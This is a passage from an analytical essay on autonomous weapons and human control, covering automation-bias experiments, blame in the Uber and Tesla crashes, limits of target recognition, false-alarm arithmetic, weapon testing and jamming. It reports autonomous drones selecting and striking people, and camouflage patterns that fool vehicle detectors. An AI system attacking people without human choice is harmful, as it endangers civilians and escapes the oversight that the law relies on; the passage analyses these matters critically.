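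Petraeus may well be right, but a human decision is no reassurance if the person making it saw a record that described a school as a military base. As on the Vincennes, accurate information existed but did not reach the person who decided. Software could have contributed without choosing anything. According to Semafor, Maven compresses hours or days of planning into minutes. With more time, someone might have looked at a newer photograph.

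### Experiments on people who review AI advice

Accident reports probably make human supervision look worse than it is, because inquiries examine failures, and nobody opens one when a supervisor stops a bad strike. One success that did become famous was in September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Experiments avoid the bias in accident reports because researchers can count both the machine errors that people catch and the ones they miss.

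Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest such study in a military setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants answered, sometimes saw advice from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, and many more people have used AI since, so the study is better evidence of the general pattern than of how soldiers would behave today.

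In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had more than 500 people play drone operators across two experiments. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of the images again without its mark and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and in about two-thirds of cases in the larger experiment.

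Deferring to random advice at that rate makes people much less accurate. Suppose someone is right 70 per cent of the time and the robot disagrees with them half the time. If they give way in two-thirds of those disagreements, whether or not they were right, they end up right in only 43 per cent of them. They are still right 70 per cent of the time when the robot agrees, so their overall accuracy falls to about 57 per cent.

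In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Adriana Salatino and colleagues found that AI advice also influenced military cadets' decisions in morally difficult cases. The cadets acted as drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk to civilians. They worked without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking and with one that favoured restraint. They reported feeling less responsible when they had either AI, which is a problem for a rule that relies on a person who expects to answer for the result.

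These experiments used simple tasks with no lives at stake. Evidence from a wider range of work is more mixed. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when people were the better judges and to hurt when the AI was. This fits the expectation that a supervisor's overrides add less as the machine improves. But a supervisor who can only call off a weapon's strikes has less scope to make things worse.

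### The moral crumple zone

When a supervisor fails to prevent harm, people tend to blame the supervisor. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it.

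The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is the usual example. On the night of 18 March 2018 she was pushing a bicycle across a road when an Uber test car hit her at 39 miles an hour. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous movements, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

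The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before acting so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms, and it gave the safety driver no warning during that second. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

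The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had looked down repeatedly during the trip, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and its inadequate safety culture as contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

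Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Elish's idea only partly fits this case. Vasquez had a working brake pedal, and a driver who was watching the road would probably have had time to use it, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber gave her a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, removed her colleague, and designed a car that would not warn her in time. Uber chose to rely on her attention, and only she was criminally charged.

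A Florida jury divided the blame differently in August 2025, holding a driver 67 per cent responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla 33 per cent. In 2019 the driver, George McGee, was using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that he was supposed to supervise, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

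Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. It said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. The verdict remains unusual, since California juries sided with Tesla in two Autopilot trials in 2023. But it shows that a court can hold both a supervisor and the company that relied on his attention responsible.

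Military supervisors are not always punished, even when they are blamed. After parts of the Vincennes inquiry leaked, Time reported that blame had fallen on the ship's crew rather than its machines, but the Pentagon punished none of them. The greater danger is that an army could satisfy the proposed rule on paper by naming an operator who has only a few seconds per strike and no independent information.

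### Remedies and the evidence for them

Limiting workload has good experimental support. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched for faults. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people became much worse at noticing its failures after about 20 minutes. They caught failures efficiently when monitoring was their only task. A weapon's supervisor should therefore have no other job, unlike Rogers, who was also fighting speedboats. Adding a second person may help less than expected. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) that two-person crews missed as many problems as people working alone.

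A minimum review time helps only if the reviewer uses it to think. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gave 199 people AI advice about the ingredients of meals. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These measures reduced blind reliance on the AI more than explanations of its advice did, although people liked the most effective measures least. Nobody has shown that the same measures would work for officers approving air strikes.

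Spending five minutes reviewing each name would be feasible for lists like Lavender's. Reviewing 37,000 names would take about 3,080 hours, which 20 analysts could finish in four weeks. A crew defending a ship from missiles may not have even 20 seconds to review a target.

Better displays address failures like the one on the Vincennes, where the altitude was available but not on the screen the captain was watching. After Minab, Central Command and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official databases by itself. The Pentagon has published no evidence that the changes reduce errors, and if CNN's sources are right, officers had ignored the alerts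 they already had. An alert that blocks a strike until a named person clears it would be harder to ignore.

Training has a mixed record. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that the Vincennes's crew had trained on Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never experienced the pressure of a real battle. Skitka's team found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems the machine had missed. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction to AI could even make sceptics trust it too much. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the Patriot shoot-downs for the Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are poor at monitoring automation and that crews need much deeper expertise than routine drills provide.

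Accountability seems to reduce errors. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants checked the automation more carefully and made fewer errors. This supports the proposed rule's requirement that a person answer for the result, provided that the person has time to check.

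Larry Lewis, who briefed the Defense Science Board on the Patriot's performance in 2003 and later advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody would check a decision afterwards, rather than whether a human or a machine made it. Armies that do not investigate their strikes cannot tell whether a new display or a longer review has saved anyone. Investigators had submitted their findings on Minab to Central Command by April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, but other armed forces using similar software could not learn from the findings while they remained unpublished.

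## Whether machines can tell whom they may attack

A machine's error rate matters more if supervisors miss many of its mistakes. A weapon that selects its own targets may have to recognise an object such as a tank, identify a person as a combatant, or detect that a combatant is surrendering or wounded. Software now recognises tanks fairly well, but nobody has shown that it can reliably identify combatants or detect when they have surrendered.

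### Appearance, conduct and context

A tank's appearance does not depend on what its crew intend, so engineers can photograph tanks from every side, label the pictures with certainty and count how often the software is right. The software may fail when a tank is far away, obscured by dust or covered with a tarpaulin, but nobody will dispute that the object was a tank.

"Combatant" is a legal status, and appearance is only evidence of it. Medics and chaplains wear uniforms, yet the law protects them. Fighters in civil wars often wear none, and farmers may carry rifles. Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting can depend on motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him as a fighter if he is taking the weapons to the enemy but not if he wants them for himself, and the two thefts could look identical on video.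 Additional Protocol I requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt.

A sharper camera would not reveal a person's motive, but information about whom they met yesterday might. Software could in principle use such information, as an intelligence analyst does, and general-purpose AI models can already describe what people in a picture are doing and suggest why. But a munition that has just detected a stranger in a field usually has no information about that person's past. A soldier watching the same video may have none either, so the difficulty is partly missing information, not only whether a human or a machine makes the judgment.

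Surrender and injury are harder still to recognise, because a soldier can become hors de combat within seconds and there is no agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave his arms in pain or stagger towards the enemy to get treatment. Sleeping and unconscious soldiers look much the same from the air, but the law allows an attack only on the sleeping one.

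The ICRC concludes that only humans can reliably judge gestures of surrender. People can do this even through a drone's camera. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut pleaded by gesture with a Ukrainian drone that had been attacking him. Its operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to Ukrainian lines. The ICRC offers no evidence that software could never judge such gestures reliably, but an army that wanted to rely on software would have to show that it can.

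Designers could program a munition to spare anyone who lies still or raises empty hands. That would protect many wounded soldiers, but it would also spare some lawful targets. The enemy would soon learn the rule, and healthy soldiers could lie down whenever they heard a drone. The army using the munition would then be tempted to switch the safeguard off.

### False alarms when combatants are few

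Even a classifier that is usually right can put civilians in danger if most of the people it examines are civilians. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people in an area are combatants. If the classifier detects 95 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilians, it flags 19 combatants and about 20 civilians. It has classified 98 per cent of the people correctly, but about half of those it flags are civilians.

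In general, if *p* is the share of combatants in the area, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged people who are civilians is

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

When combatants are rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent leaves about one civilian among the 20 people flagged. This assumes the software checks each person once. A munition that circles for half an hour may check the same people many times, with a risk of error each time.

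| | 2% false alarms, one look | 0.1% false alarms, one look | 0.1% false alarms per look, 30 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Civilians flagged | about 20 | about 1 | about 29 |
| Civilian share of those flagged | 51% | 5% | 59% |

The last column is a pessimistic estimate because it assumes that the errors are independent. The software might mistake the same farmer's hoe for a rifle every time and never be wrong about his neighbours. The true number would probably be between one and 29, and only tests that imitate a whole flight could narrow that range.

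Showing with 95 per cent confidence that software has a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent requires testing it on about 3,000 civilians without a single false alarm. If the true rate were exactly 0.1 per cent, the chance of that result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. Even software with half the permitted rate would fail the test almost four times in five. The 3,000 have to be different people, because 3,000 frames of the same ten farmers would show very little. A result from summer farmland would not cover a town or a snowfield, each of which would need its own test on 3,000 people.

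The same arithmetic applies to a few tanks among many tractors, but testers can gather 3,000 real tractors, lorries and cars, or at least pictures of them. To test a system on people, they would probably have to recruit volunteers to play villagers, and the volunteers would behave as the testers expect villagers to behave.

### What has improved on the battlefield

Drones recognise military equipment much better than they did a few years ago. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, reports that recognition ranges grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. In October 2026 a soldier told Radio Svoboda's Martyshchenko that the AI could see a target a kilometre away that he might not see at all. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating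 AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports a claim by Ukraine's defence ministry that its long-range drones can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat.

Some of the most impressive figures do not measure how accurately a system identifies targets. A Ukrainian manufacturer told the Kyiv Independent that its software had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20 to 80 per cent. But a pilot had already picked those targets, so the figure measures how well the drones follow a target. The founder of the German company Lancelot Systems told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with more than 80 per cent certainty, and demonstrated it with percentages displayed above pictures of vehicles. Such percentages are usually the software's confidence scores, which can be high even when the identification is wrong.

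People who use these systems are less impressed. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that AI-assisted drones regularly missed Russian tanks that human pilots could see, even after training on footage of such tanks. He expected this to improve with time. A developer in the same article said that detection is much less reliable when the target is only a few pixels wide, and that good thermal cameras are expensive for a drone that will destroy itself.

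Software is much worse at recognising people's status than at recognising objects. Kate Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said in 2025 in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that software trained on the war's mostly cheap analogue footage could distinguish a tank from a human. But she said that telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, "or even a soldier and a civilian, has not been solved". Cameras and models have improved since, but no army has published a test showing that software can now make these distinctions.

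*'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drones on 500,000 hours of film from the war in Ukraine. This should help drones identify vehicles much better, but it may not teach them which people they may attack. Film of past strikes shows whom the pilots attacked but often not whether they were right, so software trained on it could also learn the pilots' mistakes.

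Armies can get round the problem by choosing the area instead of the person. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Ukrainian swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier. This conflicts with the Reuters report of no known attacks on people by fully autonomous weapons. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If so, civilians' safety depended on whoever had checked that none were there. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone that picked and bombed its own target also relied on a map that a person had drawn. This can work in an empty field, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz also reports that autonomous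 weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

### New surroundings and deliberate deception

Recognition software can score well for the wrong reasons. One program, for example, identified wolves by the snow behind them. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested for this fault in software that recognises vehicles in radar images. A modern network was right 99 per cent of the time on a standard set of images of ten military vehicles. When Shaya trained and tested it on the same images with the vehicles blanked out, it was still right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, because it could identify each vehicle from the ground around it.

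Shaya then used a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types. The network scored 96.8 per cent on new images from the two plain landscapes used in training, but only 22.8 per cent at a factory, in a town and in woodland. Hiding the background raised that to 30.8 per cent, so the unfamiliar scenery had caused some of the errors, but most of the loss remained. Accuracy also fell when the radar looked down at angles not used in training. It averaged 57 per cent at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

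Telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling a tank from a tractor, so these scores do not predict a munition's error rate. Another of Shaya's results is more worrying for the farmer in case A. When the network had training images from the right angle for most vehicles but not for a few, it usually mistook those few for vehicles that its training images covered better. A munition trained on thousands of pictures of armour and hardly any of local farm machinery might likewise mistake a tractor for a tank. Outsiders can seldom check, because few military image collections are public. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) uses civilian data because of this shortage.

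An enemy will also deliberately change how things look. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian bombers on their airfields in June 2025, Russian crews repainted aircraft and put tyres on them. A researcher at the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that this could confuse image recognition. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), foliage and netting left vehicles visible but hid the features that distinguish similar types. The camouflaged test set had only 303 images, too few to establish a low error rate. Patterns that mislead software can also look ordinary to people, according to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), although the study used edited photographs rather than painted vehicles.

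Most camouflage makes a weapon miss its target, which wastes a munition but does not in itself endanger civilians. The danger grows if the attacker responds by accepting weaker matches, because the weapon will then strike more tractors as well as more disguised tanks. Confusion at the last moment can also be dangerous, because the weapon may swerve into a place where there are people. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved and hit a pile of debris.

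### Peak and dependable performance

The most capable AI models interpret images far better than the small programs that fit on a cheap drone, so they give some idea of what weapons may be able to do later. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared models with people on questions about pictures. Of the 518 questions that at least 85 per cent of people got right, there were only two that nine or more of the eleven strongest models got wrong. All eleven also correctly answered 18 questions that at least half of the people got wrong.

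The same models are less dependable than those results suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four closely related questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. To pass a group, a model had to answer all four questions correctly four times each. Those five models passed 86 per cent of the groups on average. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 93 per cent of the time on a single try but passed 74 per cent of the groups.

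Mistakes in perceiving the image accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers across all 18 models. Partly hidden or overlapping objects were a recurring cause. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. The models were particularly weak at counting, and in *HumanSightBench* (2026) none got more than 27.5 per cent of the counting questions right. A weapon would need to be able to count people to estimate how many civilians were standing near a tank.

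These scores probably understate how dependable the models are on ordinary pictures, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. People answered the original question in each group correctly 91 per cent of the time, less often than the best models, and nobody tested whether the same person would be right every time, so the study does not show that people see better. It does show that a model can score well on a single try and still fail when the judgement is repeated, and a weapon in service makes the same judgement thousands of times.

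It also casts doubt on using different programs to check each other for errors. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models, from three companies, failed the same version and had little trouble with the other three. A second program from another supplier might therefore make the same mistake and identify the tractor as a tank.

### Testing and legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but conducts such reviews as a matter of policy. Each state judges its own weapons, and the article does not specify how to test them or require states to publish the results.

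A review usually draws on tests that engineers have already done. The engineers write down what the weapon is for, including its intended targets, surroundings and weather. They test the software on recorded images that were not used to develop it, then in simulations and finally in live trials. Lawyers check whether any treaty bans the weapon, and whether users can direct it at a particular military objective and limit its effects. The lawyers consider its normal or expected use, so they might approve the munition in case A for attacking tanks on open farmland but rule out using it in towns. The GGE's draft of July 2026 included a provision for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments", which the ICRC called essential.

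The lawyers can only be as confident as the tests allow, and learning systems are hard to test. Nobody can review a trained network line by line, so testers have to sample its behaviour. Shaya's experiment shows how a sample can mislead them when the test pictures are too similar to the training pictures.

Software updates make testing harder. The ICRC says that a change in how a weapon selects or engages targets requires a new review, whether engineers made the change or it came from machine learning. Yet CSIS found that recognition models need a constant supply of new battlefield data to keep up with the enemy's disguises. If an army updated its software every month and tested each version on 3,000 new civilians in each of four settings, it would need 144,000 civilians a year. Reusing old recordings would be much easier and would show whether an update had made the software worse at something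 it used to do correctly, but not how the new version handles whatever the enemy or the farmers have changed since. An army can either freeze the software and let it grow out of date, or update it and rely on less thorough tests. Software that keeps learning during a mission is worse, because nobody has reviewed the version that strikes, and the ICRC considers such weapons likely to be unlawful in any setting.

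### The missing human baseline

Testing Arkin's claim that machines could outperform soldiers requires an error rate for each. Soldiers certainly attack the wrong people too. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a Ranger platoon 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. But calculating soldiers' error rate requires counting everyone they could have shot, including those they rightly spared, and armies do not record that.

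Counting the dead correctly is also difficult. If nobody can tell before a strike whether a man is a combatant, it may be no easier to tell afterwards. American officials told The New York Times in 2012 that their government counted all military-age men killed in a strike zone as combatants unless later intelligence cleared them. An army using that method would record very few mistakes, whether people or machines made them.

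Comparing the safety of autonomous weapons and soldiers would be unfair if they did different work. Commanders would sensibly send the weapons to open ground and soldiers into towns, and the weapons would then look safer even if they recognised civilians no better. Armies have no records comparable to the police and mileage records that let Waymo adjust for where its taxis drove.

The human standard also changes with orders. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* reports that Ukraine changed its drone training to treat fairly ambiguous targets as threats, in response to Russian violations. That raises the risk to civilians and wounded soldiers, and it could make a machine look better than humans simply because the humans had been told to be less careful. An army could compare the two more fairly by establishing who everyone was in a set of recorded scenes, then showing the same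 scenes to pilots and software. This would measure recognition, but not the effect of fear or fatigue.

### Limiting weapons to military objectives by nature

The ICRC proposes banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons and restricting the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature, which would avoid many of these problems. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks, fighter jets, warships and military radars qualify by nature. Other objects qualify only because of their location, use or purpose, such as a hill, a hotel where troops are staying or a bridge the enemy is about to cross.

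The evidence on recognition fits this proposal well. Objects that are military by nature tend to look distinctive and remain lawful targets, so engineers can write a profile for them and measure its errors. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one that targets utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians may be fleeing in the same model of truck, and recognising trucks more accurately would not protect them.

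But a munition meant to attack only tanks fully complies with this restriction and can still mistake the farmer's tractor for a tank and kill him. The target profile can also match real military vehicles that the law protects. Armies use armoured ambulances built on the same hull as their troop carriers, and a heat sensor cannot detect a red cross painted on the side. A tank whose crew are surrendering also still matches the profile. The restriction must therefore be combined with the ICRC's other limits on place and duration, along with a tested false-alarm rate and someone who can call the weapon off.

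The restriction would hamper armed forces more in some wars than in others. A navy would lose little, because its targets, such as warships and missiles, are military by nature. An army fighting insurgents who travel in pickup trucks could hardly use autonomous weapons, while the insurgents could use them against its armoured vehicles. That imbalance is a serious objection, and states that expect to fight insurgents have an obvious reason to raise it. But in those wars fighters and civilians drive the same kinds of vehicles, so the weapons would be least reliable where the restriction limits them most. The army could still attack the pickup trucks if a person chose each one.

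## Whether war leaves time and a radio link for a human decision

A person who has to choose each target needs time to look at it and a working link to the weapon. Many officers doubt that a serious war will allow either. Missiles can arrive in seconds, jamming can cut radio links, and one person cannot direct hundreds of drones. An army that waits for human approval may also lose to one that doesn't.

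### Incoming missiles

A radar 20 metres up a ship's mast can detect a missile flying five metres above the waves once it is within about 28 kilometres. The missile then reaches the ship in about a minute and a half if it is flying just under the speed of sound, or in 35 seconds at 800 metres a second. Crews of armoured vehicles have even less time. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in under a second, so nobody has time to approve each shot by Israel's Trophy system, which is mounted on tanks and shoots down rockets aimed at them.

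The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American and allied warships, is their last defence against missiles. In its automatic mode, it searches for targets, tracks them and fires by itself. It checks whether an object is approaching, whether the object could still turn sharply enough to hit the ship, and whether its speed falls within set limits. It does not check for the radio signals that identify friendly aircraft.

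Aegis, the system on the Vincennes, gives its crew more choice. Scharre's *Army of None* describes some modes in which a person must order each launch and another, called Auto-Special, in which the ship fires at anything that meets conditions the crew have set. These conditions can include a target's speed, height, direction and identification signal. The crew can prepare several sets of conditions for different threats and activate only the ones they need. A person can stop all firing with a switch. On land, Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each rocket will come down and does not fire at those heading for open ground.

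Such limits let people make much of the decision in advance. Suppose a captain permits automatic fire only at objects flying towards the ship at an altitude below 50 metres and a speed above 250 metres a second. Airliners never fly like that and other crewed aircraft seldom do, so the captain has protected them without having seen any. The captain can also restrict the gun to one sector, warn friendly pilots to stay out of it, and turn the automatic mode off when the threat has passed.

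Both waiting and automatic fire have caused harm at sea. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx gun, but the crew had not put it in automatic mode. In 1991 the Phalanx on another American frigate, the Jarrett, was in automatic mode when it fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released as a decoy, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected safely, and the inquiry blamed an officer for giving the order to fire too early.

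The objection is correct about missiles, but it only slightly weakens the proposed rule, which mostly exempts the guns that shoot them down. The difficult cases are crewed aircraft that resemble missiles, like the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. A navy or army can handle most of these cases by narrowing the conditions for automatic fire until it is unlikely to hit a person. It usually has more time to respond to aircraft that it recognises as crewed, since they fly higher and appear on radar much further away.

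### Jamming and the last kilometre

Jamming is a more serious problem because drones on the front line in Ukraine mostly attack soldiers and crewed vehicles. A pilot usually steers the drone by video over a radio link. The enemy puts jammers near whatever it wants to protect, so the link is most likely to fail just before impact. The link may also fail without jamming when the drone drops behind a hill or building.

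Both sides use terminal guidance to get round this. The pilot finds and marks a target on the screen, and the software then follows that part of the picture and steers the drone into the target. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software guides the drone over the last 100 to 1,000 metres. The pilot can still break off the attack until the link fails, after which nobody can.

The rule still allows this if the software stays on the target, because a human chose it. The human also makes that choice shortly before the strike. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes the Hornet, a Ukrainian drone that draws a red square around potential targets. It can strike at 200 kilometres an hour, covering the last kilometre in 18 seconds.

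According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Units that had needed eight or nine drones per target often needed only one or two. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial, and a strike may count as a success if it lands within a "reasonable radius". The software also helps tired or badly trained pilots, so overcoming jamming explains only part of the improvement.

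Even if the true improvement is half as large, it supports using terminal guidance, not removing the person, because a person was still choosing the targets. The improvement also came from a small part of the force. Breaking Defense reported that only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance. The technology has spread since, but *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, reports that pilots were still flying the drones to the target by hand in June 2026.

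Armies can also replace the radio link with a thin optical fibre that the drone unwinds behind it. The fibre carries the video and the pilot's commands and gives the enemy no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. They allow more human control than terminal guidance does because the pilot can watch and steer until impact.

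A fibre adds weight, can snag, and is far too short for a drone like the Hornet, which has a range of more than 100 kilometres. The objection is therefore strongest for moving targets well behind the front. Nobody can choose a particular fuel lorry before launch if it will be somewhere else an hour later. If the enemy also jams the drone's radio or satellite link, the army must either let the drone choose a lorry or give up the attack.

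### What a weapon should do when its link fails

The Bundestag's research service treats lost links as a special case in its November 2026 paper. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, quotes the passage. Losing the ability to intervene does not by itself end human control, the paper argues, and it lists conditions that others have proposed:

- The weapon may attack only a specific target that people identified beforehand, not whatever fits a general profile.
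- The area and time in which it acts alone must be extremely small.
- It must shut down or return to base when its time runs out or it leaves the area.
- Its behaviour must stay predictable if a sensor fails or conditions change.

When partly autonomous weapons lose contact today, they usually crash or destroy themselves, depending on their programming. With the German army's new loitering munitions, an operator confirms the targets that the software proposes, and the weapon continues alone only for the final approach. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich who has advised at the CCW talks, told Wiegold that under these conditions the munitions raise no problem of control if soldiers use them correctly.

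The munition in case A fails the first condition because it carries a general profile. The paper also describes a looser standard, under which unsupervised use is conceivable if the weapon's options are limited in time and space, if people can predict well enough what will happen in the area, and if they can establish beforehand that the attacks will probably be lawful. A commander could argue that the munition meets this standard on empty farmland. The two standards conflict, since a weapon limited to one identified target has hardly any options left. The stricter standard is much closer to the proposed rule.

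Suppose jamming cuts the radio link to 60 of every 100 munitions before they find a target. If those 60 must break off their attacks, the army needs two and a half times as many munitions for the same number of strikes. At the Hornet's price, the 60 lost munitions would cost $360,000, far less than a modern tank.

A more serious problem than the expense is that an enemy with good enough jammers can stop every attack if every munition aborts when it loses contact. An army facing such jamming has to choose its targets before the munition enters the jammed area, which is easier with terminal guidance that works from one or two kilometres away. If it cannot, it may fall back on artillery. The rule's supporters have to accept that some lawful attacks will fail and that a few of the alternatives will be worse for civilians.

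### One operator and many drones

Replacing soldiers with drones does not by itself reduce the number of people needed. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. CSIS reported in March 2025 that people still operated all of these machines remotely, and that swarms whose members communicate and adapt together existed only as small experiments.

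Six months later, reports described the first regular use of swarms in combat. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) reports that the drones chose for themselves when and how to attack, though in the Wall Street Journal's account of the same system, people first chose the target and the drones then worked out among themselves which would drop its bombs and when.

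Operators tire from making many decisions, but a large swarm may require only a few. If an army sends 200 drones against ten tanks, a person has to approve ten targets, not 200 flights. The drones can then divide the tanks among themselves and send a second drone when the first misses. Humans lose control only if the drones can add a target that nobody approved.

At 20 seconds per decision, one operator can handle 100 targets spread over an hour, but if all 100 appear within the same minute, 34 operators are needed. An attacker can often avoid needing so many operators by spreading out the attack or selecting targets from reconnaissance pictures beforehand. A defender cannot choose when an enemy swarm arrives, but because the swarm contains no people, the rule would usually let the defender's guns fire at it automatically, as they would at missiles.

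The objection succeeds when a swarm has to find many crewed vehicles quickly and nobody knows where they are before launch. An army trying to stop an armoured invasion could be in that position. Autonomous weapons would be safest to use there if civilians had already fled, but even then the rule would forbid them without a human veto, because it also protects the tank crews.

### Reported attacks without human choice

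Several reports suggest that machines are already choosing whom to kill, which would mean the practical objection is no longer hypothetical, but the evidence varies a great deal.

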